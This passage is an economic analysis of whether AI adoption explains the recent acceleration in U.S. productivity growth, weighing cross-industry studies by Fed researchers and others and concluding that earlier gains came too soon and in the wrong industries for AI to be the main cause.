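Comparing many industries is a better test. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a Kansas City Fed bulletin (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), matched productivity data with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew on average about two percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

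However, this compares how fast industries grew, not how much they sped up. The information sector was growing quickly long before ChatGPT, and it was likely to adopt AI early. Çakır Melek and Miller found that AI use accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than the information sector's, although manufacturers used AI less. The gains were also concentrated. The industries that contributed least, which together produce about 64% of value added, made no net contribution.

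Syverson ran a similar test with data up to 2025. Sectors that used more AI tended to show larger increases in their contribution to national productivity growth, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The correlation is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers used AI. Syverson rightly presents that result with a warning, since dropping the one sector that doesn't fit can make a hypothesis look better supported than it is. Retail is also evidence that productivity can accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI.

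None of this rules out a contribution from AI now. Syverson points out that something else could have started the acceleration and AI could since have begun to sustain it. A gain that seems tiny to a firm can matter a great deal in national figures. The finance executives' answers on revenue and staffing implied a gain of 0.6% for 2025. If every firm in the country had gained that much, AI would have supplied more than a quarter of the year's productivity growth. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) also reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though executives want to impress investors.

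For the period up to mid-2025, Carollo and colleagues' reading fits the evidence better, because the acceleration came too early and in too many of the wrong industries for AI to be the main cause. The case for AI is stronger from late 2025 onwards, when firms started using agents in larger numbers, but it rests on only a few quarters of data, which statisticians may revise. A large upward revision changed Imas's mind in March 2026, and another revision could raise or lower the 2.1%.
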